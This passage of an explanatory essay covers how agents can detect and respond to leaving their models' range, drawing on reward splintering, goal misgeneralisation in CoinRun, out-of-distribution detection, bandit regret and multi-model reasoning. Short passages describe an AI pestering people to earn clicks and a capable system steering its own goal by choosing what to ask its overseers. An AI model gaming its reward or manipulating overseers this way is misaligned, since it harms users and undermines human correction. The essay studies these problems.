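where q⁻¹(A) contains all the new environments that correspond to A. Adding the size of the molecules to the ideal gas law gives the more accurate van der Waals equation. A litre of gas at a certain temperature and pressure was one environment in the old model. In the new one it becomes several, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of carbon dioxide.

Armstrong's main example comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory handles two kinds of object. "Rubes" are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night and contain palladium, while "bleggs" are blue, furry eggs that glow and contain vanadium. A robot earns a point for each rube it finds. At first its model includes only colour and texture, and it counts red objects. It later adds shape and glow to the model, and then meets a red, furry egg that does not glow and contains vanadium.

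| What the robot counts | Rube | Blegg | Red, dark, furry egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cube | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of red, smooth, cube and dark | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | −½ |

All four rules fit every object the robot has met before, even the last rule, which treats redness as a fault. Armstrong says a refinement *splinters* a goal when several natural ways of carrying the goal over agree about the old environments but disagree about the new ones. Without the word "natural", any new object would splinter every goal, because rules like "count red objects except this one" would also qualify. Armstrong suggests counting only rules that are simple to state, but which rules are simple depends on the features one starts with.

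The robot can check a prediction about the egg by cutting it open, but no measurement or better model can show whether the egg *should* count as a rube, because that depends on why somebody wanted rubes. If the factory needs palladium, the egg is worthless, but if it needs red ornaments, the egg may be fine. De Blanc (2011) had already pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent with an undefined goal can't plan until it has settled what the goal means. People face the same problem. Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist, and whose loyalties were compatible until Yugoslavia broke up.

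### Caution and advice

*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests how an agent could detect and respond to this problem. In its example, an AI system talks with people, who click "happy" or "disappointed" afterwards, and its reward is the click. It later notices that people who click "happy" nearly always smile, so its reward could just as well have been for smiles. The distinction makes no difference until the system meets people who smile and leave without clicking, or who are bored and click at random.

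The system gives each candidate reward r a weight f(r), which is larger if r is simple and fits the data that people have labelled. It then calculates

Σ f(r) m(r) − m( Σ f(r) r ),

where m(r) is the most of r that it could expect to get by pursuing r alone. The first term adds up what it could get from each candidate separately. The second is the most it could get from the weighted mixture with a single policy. Suppose clicks and smiles each have a weight of one half, and the system has three policies.

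| Policy | Clicks | Smiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pester people until they click | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Tell jokes and never mention the buttons | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Have a helpful conversation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The result is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. If one policy scored 1.0 for both, the result would be zero and the system could ignore the ambiguity.

When the number is high, a cautious system can judge each policy by its worst score, which favours the helpful conversation. This protects people only if something close to what they want is among the candidates. The system can also ask people a question that separates the candidates, such as whether a smile without a click counts. But, as the proposal acknowledges, a system that can predict the answer to each question could choose its own goal by choosing what to ask. People could label some questions as manipulative, but a capable enough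 system could predict those labels too, and would then have to extend the goal by its own judgement.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals fit the training equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. The video game CoinRun is a standard test of this. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents often learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) built an agent that handles new levels correctly without any information about the rewards in them. But CoinRun has only two obvious candidate goals, and there are many more candidates for what happiness means. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI systems will need the general ability to extend a concept safely beyond the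 context that defined it.

All these methods depend on the agent noticing the relevant feature. A system that never records whether people smile can't detect when clicks stop predicting smiles.

### Can an agent recognise unfamiliar situations?

An agent could try to notice that it has left its model's range by checking whether a situation looks unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the two most common ways of doing this with trained networks. One measures how far the network's internal features for a new input are from its features for the training inputs, and the other measures how uncertain the network's answer is.

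Methods based on distance and on uncertainty can both fail because a network is trained only to separate its own categories. In one test, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. The distance method rated a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Methods based on uncertainty also did badly. Across 14 image networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Familiar images can cause false alarms too, since a photograph of several objects raises uncertainty about which one to name.

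The usual remedies didn't solve the problem. One is to train several networks and compare their answers, which shows how much the training data leave undecided. But more data from familiar situations make the networks agree more, even about things none of them has seen, so this method can get worse as data accumulate. Another is to add a category for "anything else". One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then correctly put bottles and cans in the "anything else" category, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Performance improved with network size, but slowly.

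Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't detect the edge of a model's range. A model may work well on scans from a new hospital even though they look different. Treating all unfamiliar inputs as dangerous can also reduce accuracy. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on unrelated images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by more than 10%. In the cod fishery, by contrast, the inputs might have looked familiar even though the model no longer fit, because an ordinary catch rate had come to mean a much smaller stock.

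### Consistency and diligence

If an agent eventually learns whether its predictions were right, it can monitor its errors instead of its inputs. One bad prediction may be chance, so Kummerfeld and Danks recommend looking for a series of observations that would be very improbable under the old model. The agent can then re-estimate the model, giving old data less weight, or expand the model to include the factor that changed.

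They define two properties that a method of estimation should ideally have.

- A method is *consistent* if, when the right model never changes, the chance that its estimate is as close as you like to that model approaches 100% as data accumulate.
- A method is *diligent* if, after a change, some fixed number of new observations gives it at least some fixed chance of being close to the new right model, however much old data it has seen.

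Suppose an agent is estimating a quantity whose average jumps from 10 to 20. If it takes the mean of all its observations, and it had 1,000 before the jump, it needs another 9,000 to reach 19. If it had a million, it needs another nine million. This method is consistent but not diligent. Taking the mean of only the last 100 observations is diligent, because 100 new observations always replace the old ones. But if single observations typically miss the average by 5, this estimate will typically be off by 0.5 however long the agent keeps observing, so the method isn't consistent.

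Kummerfeld and Danks prove that, in nearly all realistic cases, no method can be both. A coin shows why.

1. While the coin is fair, a consistent method's chance of answering "about 80% heads" must shrink towards zero as the tosses accumulate.
2. Somebody then swaps the coin for one that lands heads 80% of the time, and the method sees 20 more tosses. A fair coin could have produced the same 20 results. The new coin makes any such sequence at most 1.6²⁰ times as likely as a fair coin does, which is about 12,000 times.
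3. The method's chance of answering "about 80%" is therefore at most 12,000 times what it would have been if nobody had swapped the coin.
4. With enough fair tosses beforehand, that earlier chance is below one in a million. The method's chance of getting the new answer right is then at most 1.2%, and a longer history makes it smaller still.
5. The same argument works for any other fixed number of new tosses, with a different multiplier. No fixed number is enough, so the method isn't diligent.

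The argument fails if the new data would have been impossible under the old model. If the old coin had two heads, a single tail proves that somebody has swapped it. A consistent method can also catch up with any single change eventually, but it can't guarantee a maximum delay that holds however long the world was stable before.

An agent can avoid the conflict for a particular change by adding the cause of that change to the model. A cod model that included fishing technology could have remained valid as the boats improved. But every model leaves something out, and the next change may come from a factor it omits.

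### The cost of reacting slowly

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, calculate what a similar conflict costs a gambler who chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler's *regret* is the average shortfall compared with someone who always plays whichever machine is best at the time. If the payouts never change, good strategies have a regret that grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays, T. They achieve this by rarely playing machines that have done badly, which makes them slow to discover that one has improved. Under mild conditions,

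regret with a change ≥ C × T / (regret without a change),

where C depends on the payouts and the left side is an average over when the change happens. If we set C to 1 for illustration, a strategy that loses 9 over 10,000 plays in a stable world must lose about 1,100 if a machine improves for a while. A strategy that accepts a loss of 100 in the stable world might keep the other loss to 100 too.

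In a simulation, three machines paid out 50%, 30% and 40% of the time. The third rose to 90% at play 3,000 and fell back to 40% at play 5,000. A standard strategy that uses all past results responded quickly to the rise, because it had played the third machine so little, but took a very long time to return to the first machine after the fall. After 2,000 plays at 90%, a machine's average takes another 8,000 plays at 40% to fall to 50%.

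A strategy that used only a window of recent plays recovered much sooner. But the best window length depends on how often the payouts change. For 10,000 plays with payouts between 0 and 1, the recommended window is about 430 plays if there will be two changes and 86 if there will be fifty. For payouts that drift gradually, *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that using a window, gradually discounting old data, and restarting completely at regular intervals all achieve close to the best possible worst-case performance, as long as the total change is limited.

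An agent that expects its situation to change therefore has to accept some extra error while the situation is stable. How much it should accept depends on whether missing a change does more harm than a false alarm. For the cod fishery, a false alarm would have meant a smaller catch for a few years.

### Keep, switch, average or hold back

An agent that might notice a change too late can still choose how to use its models. Each way of using them requires some knowledge of their ranges.

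| Response | What the agent needs to know | What happens if it crosses a boundary unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one wide but rough model | That the model's error is tolerable wherever the agent may go | It has no other model to contradict the wrong answer |
| Switch between narrow models | Where each range ends, and which one the agent is in | It relies on a precise answer that may be badly wrong |
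| Average several models | That their errors tend to cancel, and how much weight each deserves | The failed model pulls the average away from the truth |
| Hold back | When no model is within tolerance, and which default action is safe | It acts when it should have waited |

Switching models works well when it is easy to see where the current one stops fitting. *Reducing Agents* describes a robot that always wins at Connect 4, a game in which players drop discs into a grid. "It wants to win" predicts the robot's moves well until somebody briefly covers the top of the grid. The robot then lets go of its disc anyway and doesn't detect that it never made a move. Someone could have predicted this from the source code, but using the code is much slower. Someone who knows that interference breaks the simple model can use that model for ordinary games and consult the code when somebody interferes.

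The cod scientists had a choice of models too. Besides the catch figures, they had surveys by trawlers with standard equipment, whose results kept a fairly stable relation to the size of the stock. The surveys were expensive, so there were few of them, and they gave much lower estimates than the catch figures. The scientists were unsure how to reconcile the two, so they took the average. Suppose the true stock was 100,000 tonnes, as the surveys estimated, and the estimate from catch figures was 300,000. The average is 200,000, so a limit meant to allow a fifth of the stock to be caught would allow two fifths. By averaging, the scientists also ignored the disagreement between the estimates, which was their best evidence that a model had failed.

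Agreement between models can also mislead, because the models may share an artefact, as Levins's two population models did. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) object to treating the spread of several models' forecasts as a probability distribution. A forecaster can vary the starting conditions of one model systematically, but there are infinitely many possible model structures, and the few that people have built aren't a representative sample.

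*Multi-Model Reasoning in Economics* (Jhun, 2023) describes how the Bank of England's economists combined models more selectively. Their main model, COMPASS, was deliberately simple. It had 15 observable variables and no banks, and a suite of more than fifty other models covered some of what it left out. To study a credit crunch, the economists first used a model that includes banks to calculate how far household spending would fall. To produce the same fall in COMPASS, they chose to raise the "risk premium", which makes borrowing more expensive. They then used COMPASS to work out the effects on the rest of the economy. They could also check a forecast against a weighted average of statistical models.

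This let them keep a model they understood and still use it for a situation outside its range. It worked only because they already knew that COMPASS had no banks. They also had to judge which disturbance to use, and any error in the model with banks would carry over into COMPASS. If a crisis began in a part of the economy that none of the models included, the whole suite could miss it. Jhun quotes the economist Dani Rodrik's view that economists are unlikely ever to find a general-purpose model. That is a reason to keep many models, but economists still need a way to decide which to trust.

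### When to distrust a simulation

"Big Surprise" is Thompson and Smith's term for an event that a model can't produce. The model can't give the chance of such an event, so people who take its probabilities at face value in effect set that chance to zero.

How an agent can estimate how reliable a model is depends on the task. In "weather-like" tasks, forecasters can compare many predictions with what happened and learn how far ahead their model is useful. In "climate-like" tasks, the outcome comes too late to help with the decision, so they have to rely on expert judgement and on how well the model reproduces the past. For example, climate models gave a range for the global temperature in 2100 that contained 90% of their results. In its 2013 report, the UN climate panel judged that the real temperature had about a one-third chance of falling outside that range, rather than 10%.

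Thompson and Smith also warn that in a chaotic system, a tiny error in a model's equations can grow just as a tiny error in the starting conditions does. They conclude that even the best probability forecasts from a slightly wrong model will be wildly wrong. This is too strong as a general claim, since all weather models are slightly wrong but still give useful probabilities for tomorrow. Their warning is still a good reason to set a time limit on each forecast and ignore the model beyond it.

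Thompson and Smith apply this advice in their work with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that decides within 72 hours of an alert whether to release money. Forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan are reliable several days ahead, so the charities can act on them. For some other hazards, they expect forecasts to contain almost no information. In those cases, they would advise the charities to set the forecast aside and decide on social, economic and practical grounds, because even the best available forecast would only slow the charities down.

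Holding back can also do harm, so an agent shouldn't do it at every doubt. Suppose acting on a failed model loses £50,000 and ignoring a sound one loses £1,000. The agent should then hold back if the chance that the model has failed is above about 2%. If the losses were reversed, it should keep using the model unless that chance is above about 98%. The agent can't get this probability from the model itself, so it has to estimate it from the model's past errors, disagreement with other models, or what it knows about the things the model leaves out.
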